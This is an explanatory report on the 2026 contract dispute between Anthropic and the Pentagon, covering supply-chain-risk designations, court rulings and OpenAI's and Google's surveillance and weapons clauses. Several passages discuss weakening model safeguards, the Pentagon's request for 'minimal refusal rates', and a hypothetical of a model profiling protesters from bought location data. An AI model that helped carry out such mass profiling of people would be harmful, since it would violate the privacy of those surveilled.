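On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made Michael's bargaining position a rule. In a memorandum setting out the department's new AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The order appeared in a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The phrase "any DoW contract" seems broad enough to cover contracts with the prime contractors that supplied Claude.

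The memorandum bound the department's officials but not Anthropic, which could still refuse the term and lose the work. It made a compromise harder, though, because Michael could no longer accept a restriction without departing from the secretary's written instruction, and any exception for Anthropic would have invited its rivals to ask for one too. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department already had a coherent published strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems, and criticizes it for starting to pursue that strategy through threats and punitive measures in January and February.

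Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June in a 346-page court file. After several weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei had not revised his view, and he restated the two restrictions. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted ways. In another message, he cited threats to the country and asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful use.

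Amodei answered that a promise to obey the law would not prevent domestic surveillance, because US law allows some of it. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. The Pentagon was reluctant to accept because it had come to depend on Claude. Michael said in the podcast that the department was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others. Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026) that he had voiced the same worry by early March.

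Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures cited in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). This is a reason to read his account with some caution, but it does not explain the department's position, since Hegseth's memorandum imposed the same term on every AI supplier.

News reports in January and February made both positions public, and one quoted Hegseth saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei called for firm limits on both uses in a January essay, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. In their emails both men complained about the "noise". Officials also cited the Anthropic executive's question to Palantir about the raid in Venezuela. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company had been "trying to get classified information",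 which goes further than accusing it of questioning whether the use was proper. An Anthropic spokesman denied that the company had expressed any concern to Palantir.

Competition gave the department another way to put pressure on Anthropic. By late February, officials were saying that the other leading developers had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. Each new supplier made it a little easier for the department to do without Claude, but none had yet replaced it. On the day of Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, a defence official told Axios that the talks continued only because "we need them and we need them now".

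### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and his officials on 24 February. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with Anthropic. He did not suggest that its models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them. But he finished by giving the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 p.m. in press reports) to accept "all lawful uses". Michael later remembered Hegseth allowing a week, but Anthropic had three days.

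Hegseth threatened to immediately designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

| | Supply-chain-risk designation | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it implies about Anthropic | Its products endanger national security systems | National defence needs its products |
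| What happens to Claude at the Pentagon | The department stops using it | Anthropic has to keep supplying it |
| What happens to the two restrictions | They leave with the model | The government tries to override them |
| Effect on Anthropic's other business | Defence contractors may have to drop Claude | Customers stay, but military orders come first |

The designation threatened the company's income more than losing the Pentagon agreement would. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but a designation could drive away any company that sold to the military and used Claude for something else. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the *Post* that the obvious response to a failed negotiation was to cancel the contract. But cancelling would have meant losing Claude, so officials who wanted to keep it had reason to look for a stronger measure.

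### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had not made before but was already preparing to make.

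The simplest way to use the Act against Anthropic would have been to order the Claude models it already made. The company would then have had to serve the military first if computing capacity was short. This might not have solved the Pentagon's problem, because Anthropic was willing to sell Claude and they disagreed about the terms.

It is doubtful that the government could have dictated those terms. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have pointed out that it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The government could have replied that Anthropic regularly changes that policy for its government customers, so the two restrictions were not fixed terms. The Commerce Department can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject.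 Experts the *Post* consulted disagreed about whether the law could apply at all, and Albergotti noted that Anthropic might argue it does not cover software.

Axios described a more ambitious version of the threat, in which the Act would force Anthropic to "tailor its model to the military's needs". The company's researchers would then have to train a model they did not want to build. The same rules generally let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, which arguably includes a custom model. A custom model may also have been unnecessary, because the two restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract and the department mainly needed Anthropic to give up a clause.

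### Why the two threats fit badly together

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The California court later made the same point about Hegseth's proposal.

A defender of the department could say that it can consistently consider a supplier both indispensable and untrustworthy. A country that buys all its fuel from an unfriendly neighbour may see the neighbour that way, and the neighbour is dangerous because the country depends on it. Alternative threats also need not be consistent with each other, because the official making them intends to carry out only one.

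This defence explains why officials were anxious about Anthropic, but it does not justify these particular remedies. The designation power exists to keep out suppliers who might sabotage a system. If officials feared that Anthropic would hide something in Claude, forcing its resentful staff to keep supplying new versions would have increased the danger, especially since the department said it could not fully inspect a model. Without a fear of sabotage, they had little basis for the designation. The senior official who spoke to Albergotti on the day of the meeting went further than Hegseth reportedly had by presenting the two measures as a package. Under that package, the government would have compelled Anthropic to supply a product while barring its own agencies from using it.

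The two threats make more sense together as a bargaining tactic. The designation could hurt Anthropic's business if it walked away, and the government could use the Act to stop it from leaving. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, called the threat to use the Act "a literal nuclear option" that ought to worry other companies. A developer deciding whether to work with the military would have to consider that a successful product might later give the government a reason to seize control of it.

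### The last draft and the refusal

Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer before the deadline. Anthropic rejected it. The company told Fortune (2026) that the new draft contained "legalese" that would have let the department disregard the safeguards. The day before the deadline, Amodei wrote in an email to Michael that the department's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". According to a news summary on Circlo, officials also wanted to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which is consistent with other reports that commercial data on Americans was the last obstacle.

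The remaining gap between the two sides may have been small. On 4 March, after the government had begun to penalise Anthropic, Michael reviewed the company's latest draft with his lawyers and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had come very close to a deal. But two drafts can be almost identical and still differ in the few words that decide whether a clause restricts anything.

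The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses the restrictions forbade. He called allowing "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request". If that was true, accepting the restrictions would have had little effect on the military in the short run. The department objected because accepting them would set a precedent and because it might need autonomous weapons later.

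Amodei publicly refused that evening, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values and repeated that the law had not caught up with AI, but he supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

His position on weapons was less absolute. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as vital to defending democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he repeated that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and said that proper safeguards for deploying them did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make these systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The offer suggests that he wanted to delay these weapons more than to prevent them.

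Michael replied on X that Amodei was a liar with a "God-complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. In the podcast, he recalled the company "pulling out" that Thursday while calling Trump a dictator. Amodei's statement does not mention Trump, and O'Brien (2026) reported that Anthropic said at the time it was not walking away from negotiations. Amodei wrote that he hoped the department would reconsider. He said that if the department preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch and keep Claude available on the terms the company had already proposed for as long as the military needed it.

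## The penalties imposed after the refusal

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, when Anthropic still had more than an hour to meet Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". In a post on X at 5:14 p.m., Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and ordered his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. The department issued two formal designations, under different statutes, on 3 March.

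| Measure | What it forbade | Whom it bound | Intended duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All use of Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency | Permanent, after a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the military | Permanent, starting at once |
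| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Supplying Anthropic products for national security systems | The Pentagon and its contractors on those systems | Permanent |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Using Anthropic products in the Pentagon contracts it covers | The Pentagon and its contractors on those contracts | No fixed end |

### The two posts

In his post, Trump complained that Anthropic had tried to make the military obey its terms of service. He cited no statute and did not claim that Claude was unsafe. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, although Amodei had offered the day before to help with a transition.

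Hegseth's contractor ban was potentially much more damaging. Read literally, it barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. It also covered Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon and offer Claude on their clouds, so full enforcement might have made it hard for Anthropic to serve anyone.

Anthropic replied the same day that Hegseth had no authority for such a ban, because a designation under Section 3252 could affect only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban and did not defend it, but Hegseth never withdrew it. When a judge considered blocking it in March, the government's lawyer would not agree to an order against it and said the department would "take action as needed".

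A contractor could not safely ignore the ban even if it was invalid. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires, so it could have punished a company by quietly giving the next contract to someone else. Several law firms advised clients that it might be best to re-evaluate their relationship with Anthropic.

### What Section 3252 allows

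Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. A supplier or a hostile intelligence service might hide malicious code in a component. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, to spy on or disrupt it. The department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

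The secretary can use the statute to keep a supplier out of systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. He can also exclude technology a contractor buys to put into such a system, but not equipment the contractor uses only incidentally while doing the work. So a company building a missile-warning network could not include Claude in it, but could still use Claude for its own accounting.

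Before excluding anyone, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must then notify congressional committees and explain which alternatives he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

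The department completed this process in four days, after Hegseth had publicly called his decision final. In a four-page memorandum written on 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this met the statute's definition of a risk. The department's chief information officer, rather than the under secretary for intelligence, supplied the risk analysis. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss alternatives. He gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the company did not see Michael's reasoning until after it had sued.

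### What Section 4713 allows

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of risk is broader because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," not only an adversary. The section also applies to almost all information technology, including cloud services and products with embedded software, whether or not they are part of a national security system.

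The 2018 Act offers two ways to exclude a supplier. The Secretaries of War and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence can each issue broad orders that prohibit agencies from buying a product or make them remove it. They must first consult an interagency council and receive its recommendation. Hegseth instead used Section 4713, which any agency can use for its own purchases. According to TechNet and its co-signatories, it permits four actions:

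- excluding a supplier that does not meet qualification requirements meant to reduce supply-chain risk
- excluding a supplier whose risk rating is unacceptable
- finding that a supplier is not responsible enough to receive a contract
- excluding a supplier as a subcontractor, or withholding approval of it

An agency can apply these actions to one purchase or a class of purchases. It must normally give the supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the statute lets an agency head delay the notice when national security is urgently at stake. The Pentagon's designation took effect immediately, and the trade associations argue that the department did not follow the required process.

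Section 4713 affects contractors through standard clauses in nearly all federal contracts. Where a designation applies, it covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. A programmer who asks Claude to draft code for a Pentagon logistics system would probably break the rule, even if the finished system doesn't contain Claude. TechNet and its co-signatories said their members had spent weeks trying to find out how the rule applied to products that already included work done with Claude, and still could not tell.

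Section 4713 therefore reaches further than Section 3252 inside the Pentagon. But neither designation let Hegseth stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated business, or decide what other departments could buy. To exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, a civilian agency would have had to make its own determination and give notice, and Trump's post ordered every agency to act without taking either step. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation letter covered Claude only when it was used as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

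### How the agencies complied

Civilian agencies began complying within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the director of the agency that regulates housing finance announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

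More agencies followed over the next week. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed or suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its own teams to pause projects that used the company's models. Not every agency complied. The California court later found that some of those Anthropic sued had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

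Most of these agencies, including a housing regulator, had no part in the argument about weapons. The agencies generally gave the president's order, rather than any problem with Claude, as their reason for no longer using it.

The Pentagon moved more slowly because it depended more on Claude. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". He also told them to take the products off purchasing lists and add the ban to current and future contracts with defence companies. The department expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, but barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the D.C. Circuit.

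On 26 March, the California court suspended the posts after 27 days in force and the Section 3252 designation after 23. Its order restored the situation that existed before the posts, but still let the Pentagon lawfully switch to other suppliers. The Section 4713 designation remained in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department did not explain how it counted a workflow, so the figure is hard to interpret. Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked the company out of its building "forever".

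### What the penalties cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that if all the penalties stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, so the company evidently expected to lose most of that revenue from customers other than the Pentagon itself.

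More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it.

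But an inquiry may not lead to a cancellation, and Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger because it made its estimate while asking a court for help. The estimate also assumed that the penalties would stay in force, and the court suspended most of them within a month. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

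After the posts, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about June, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which he considers slow growth by Anthropic's standards. His explanations are disappointing models, problems with data retention, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season, none of which involves the Pentagon.

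The threat looked severe in the winter, but Anthropic's growth had made it much easier to absorb by the autumn. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, that would have been about 21% of a year's revenue at February's rate, but only about 18% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic's growth shows that the penalties, in the weakened form that remained after the first month, did not cripple the company. But it might have grown even faster without them. If a bank chose another model in March because of the headlines, the lost sale would not appear in any revenue figure.

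Anthropic still treated the dispute as a risk when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies must file before such a sale, is dated 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

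These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such filings, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one. The warnings are also not limited to the Pentagon. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a general risk from the government's actions and attitudes towards the company.

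One such action came in June, when the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models. Fortune discussed the controls and the Pentagon dispute together because Hegseth boasted about expelling Anthropic while the company was sending staff to Washington to argue against the controls. His remark shows continuing hostility, but it isn't evidence that officials imposed the controls to punish Anthropic for keeping the two restrictions.

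### The government's continued interest in Claude

On the morning of 4 March, the day after the department designated Anthropic, Michael sent Amodei the email saying they were "very close" to a deal. He added that he hoped the new wording would work because he was "running out of time". In his memorandum two days earlier, he had called the company hostile and the risk "unacceptable".

The email makes more sense if Michael mainly saw the designation as pressure to reach a deal. A defender of the department could say that he was trying to remove the risk by settling the dispute that had caused it. But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and a new contract would not have removed that danger.

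Officials' interest revived in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model released first for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access to the model, and later gave access to government partners. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials held talks, which Anthropic called "productive and constructive". The press reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

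The NSA's reported use is the most awkward for the government because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. If the reports were right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while under orders to remove the company's products. NASA's use is easier to explain because the California court had suspended Trump's order by then.

The department might have had a good reason to make an exception. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is useful to defenders. They could run it on an isolated network and check each result before acting on it, so a hidden fault would do less harm there than in a system directing a battle. The government did not offer the court this explanation or any other. According to the California court, the government was still discussing Mythos with Anthropic by late August for "an array of sensitive contexts".

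*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported on 3 September that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic, after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prompted a public correction from Michael. *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Michael insisting that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defence industry.

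### Which exclusions apply in December 2026

Michael was right, even though the California court had ruled for Anthropic a week earlier, on 27 August. That court struck down the directives in the two posts and the Section 3252 designation, but it had no power over the Section 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September, and it is the only one of the four measures still in force.

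Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the remaining limits apply to the military's use of Claude and to defence contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, and that the judges delayed the effect of their ruling. The delay changes little in practice, because no court ever suspended this designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

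Civilian agencies may therefore buy and use Claude again, but they don't have to. An aircraft manufacturer may use it to design an airliner, but not to design a fighter jet under a Pentagon contract that the designation covers. Some companies may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep the two kinds of work separate. If Anthropic wins the rehearing, its contractor customers will no longer face that choice, but the Pentagon can still buy AI from another company.

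## What OpenAI and other developers agreed to instead

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would use his company's models on its classified networks. Nolan reported that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic hours earlier. According to Axios, the department and OpenAI had begun working on an alternative as the talks with Anthropic deteriorated.

OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scores. It claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also asked the government to offer every developer the same terms, and told officials that they should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

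OpenAI could legally have asked for almost any limit. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that restrictions on government use depend on how an agency buys a product and what the parties negotiate. OpenAI has published only a few paragraphs of its contract. Definitions or other clauses in the unpublished text could strengthen or weaken the published limits.

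### The February text

The published text first lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". It then limits the system's use for weapons, surveillance and policing, but each limit refers to existing law or policy.

On weapons, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit doesn't apply if nothing requires human control. Directive 3000.09, the main policy, doesn't require a person to approve each target. A lethal autonomous weapon that had passed the department's reviews could therefore probably use OpenAI's model without breaching this clause, whereas Anthropic's ban would forbid such a use.

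The surveillance clause prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Transformer criticised nearly every part of it. The department's agencies already buy phone-location data without a warrant, so they may not consider it "private". Any constraint, perhaps a supervisor's signature, arguably makes monitoring "constrained". The final phrase ties the ban to the laws agencies cite when they buy the data.

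The policing clause forbids using the AI for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and by other laws.

OpenAI's staff defended the February text with more confidence than it deserved. Boaz Barak, who works on safety there, said the agreement didn't permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers, but he could not point to a clause prohibiting it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. She later conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but still said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Her concession is reasonable, since no AI developer can stop an agency from buying data. But a developer can refuse to let its model analyse the data, and the February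 text did not clearly do that.

### The additions of 2 March

After a weekend of criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract. Altman told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, acknowledged that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

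OpenAI published two new sentences on 2 March, but Axios reported that day that the parties had not yet formally signed them. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of these people, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

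The new text is much better than the old one. It explicitly mentions purchased data and doesn't depend on the words "unconstrained" or "private". It also omits the word "mass", so it appears to protect individual Americans as well as large groups. In that respect it goes further than Anthropic's ban.

Most of the criticism concerned the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The digital-rights group EFF called such terms "weasel words", and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the language about intent was a "get out of jail free card". Agencies could argue that the ban doesn't cover Americans' messages that they collect incidentally.

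The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is also open to argument. It could mean that the ban fits existing law, or that it forbids only what existing law forbids. "The Department understands" introduces the department's interpretation, which is weaker than a direct promise. But because the department put that interpretation in writing, it would probably have trouble persuading a court that it had meant something else.

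OpenAI published the new text with an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but neither of the published sentences includes this. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, doubted that it was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI out of urgent intelligence work on the war in Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said such an exclusion belonged in a contract rather than a tweet. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms but told one questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

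Even a binding exclusion would leave a gap, because parts of the military outside the intelligence agencies also analyse data about people. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with that command when it gave the assurance. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. The contract doesn't contradict the assurance, since Cyber Command is a military command, but it shows that OpenAI can keep the assurance and still work with an organisation close to the NSA.

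Oddly, the Pentagon accepted a limit on bought data from OpenAI on a Monday, after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed over the same subject the previous Friday. One possible explanation is that the limit barely constrained the department, because it covered only intentional surveillance and the agencies most likely to want the data were not going to use the system anyway. Another, compatible with the first, is that the department cared more about which company was asking. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas".

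### One request under four clauses

Suppose the Pentagon has bought a year of phone-location records from a broker. An analyst picks out 20,000 phones that were at a protest in an American city and asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships, and to write a short profile of each.

An "any lawful use" contract adds no limits beyond the law, so whether an analyst may keep records on protesters depends on the analyst's purpose. The Privacy Act generally stops agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their right to protest, but it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. An analyst who simply dislikes the protesters would have trouble getting approval, but would have a better chance by citing a threat to a nearby base.

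Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans almost certainly forbids the request, even if the department's lawyers approve it. The ban probably does not forbid profiling one protester, because monitoring a single person is hard to describe as mass surveillance.

OpenAI's February text probably allows the request. The department could say that the purchased records are not private information and that its own rules constrain the analyst.

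On an ordinary reading, the text of 2 March forbids this, because the analyst is deliberately monitoring Americans with commercially acquired data, whether he profiles 20,000 people or one. But if he says he is looking for foreign agents in the crowd, the department could argue that it is deliberately monitoring only the foreigners. It might also argue that records labelled with advertising IDs are not "identifiable", or that writing a single profile is not "tracking", since the published text defines neither word.

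| Clause | Everyone at the protest | One American who attended | The crowd, in a search for foreign agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed if the purpose is lawful | Allowed if the purpose is lawful | Allowed, and easier to justify |
| Anthropic's ban | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden, since most of the people profiled are American |
| OpenAI, February | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
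| OpenAI, 2 March | Forbidden on an ordinary reading | Forbidden on an ordinary reading | Open to dispute |

The table covers only what each clause permits. Anthropic would never see the request if it went to Claude Gov. OpenAI might see it if its monitoring works as the company describes, but it couldn't tell from a list of coordinates that the phones belong to Americans or that the department bought the data.

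### Whether a change in the law could loosen OpenAI's terms

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow today's standards even if the rules changed. Mulligan said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day the contract was signed.

The published text doesn't support this claim. It specifies the version of only one rule, Directive 3000.09 ("dtd 25 January 2023"). The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. "Department policy" has no date either.

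The dated directive also helps little because it appears in the sentence about testing weapons, while the sentence about human control refers to whatever department policy requires. If the Pentagon removed the need for human judgment from its policy, OpenAI could at best insist on the 2023 testing standards. This could soon matter because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

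In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) doubt that OpenAI could insist even on those, because they read the testing sentence as a description of the directive rather than a promise to follow it. They also point out that lawyers who want a contract to keep the law as it stood on a certain date use a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements, but the published text has no such clause. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), savings banks had agreed with the government to comply with all "applicable" statutes and regulations, and the Supreme Court took this to include future ones.

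Howard and Versweyveld also argue, correctly, that the government cannot give up its power to legislate by contract. This is less relevant because in the main cases they cite, a new law prohibited or undid something that a contract had promised. A law that loosened the surveillance rules would only permit the Pentagon to do more, and the department could keep a promise to do less without defying Congress. So OpenAI could probably have preserved today's standards by writing them into the contract.

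The 2 March text partly does this by naming the use of bought data directly. A reference to current law can also work in OpenAI's favour. When the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling strengthened protection of location data in June, the contract's "applicable law" became stricter too.

### Cloud hosting, the safety stack and OpenAI's staff

In addition to relying on the contract's wording, OpenAI says it provides models only through the cloud, controls its own safety stack, has staff with security clearances working with the government, and can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

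OpenAI's claim that cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons assumes that the model must run on the weapon itself. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, argues that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. This is correct in principle, though an enemy could jam the connection.

The safety stack is potentially OpenAI's best protection. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack and can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic cannot do this with Claude Gov. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that OpenAI's control of the system might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the contractual limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also criticised other developers for weakening their models' safeguards in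 national security work and relying on usage policies instead. It did not name them, but Anthropic did build Claude Gov to refuse fewer requests.

OpenAI also agreed to "all lawful purposes", so it is unclear what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. Either the department loses a use that the contract promised, or OpenAI has to let the request through. Transformer quotes Tillipman as saying that the answer depends on unpublished language. Astral Codex Ten's contributors could not see how OpenAI's methods would enforce its red lines unless it was allowed to block some lawful uses, and they found it strange that the company had not shown the clause allowing this.

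*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract update, released in September through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted a version of the update. OpenAI said that the released version was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to delete it. A government lawyer confirmed that the released version was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

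OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right. But the released documents show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, so it might seek changes to the safety stack. Transformer doubts that OpenAI, having seen what happened to Anthropic, would refuse a request from the department to remove a safeguard.

The staff exist, but it is unclear how much they can check. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that a contract amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in military settings, including combatant commands. The amendment describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. They may notice problems while doing this, but it is awkward for engineers to police a system they are there to make work. A section headed "System Oversight" might contain more detail, but the government redacted all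 of it.

Terminating the contract has the same weaknesses for OpenAI as for any developer, except that OpenAI could cut off service if it really controls the hosting. Anthropic could only stop supplying new models. OpenAI said it didn't expect the government to break the terms. Altman told employees in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

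### What Google signed

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks. The contract also states that users "should not" apply the system to mass surveillance at home or to autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports this wording.

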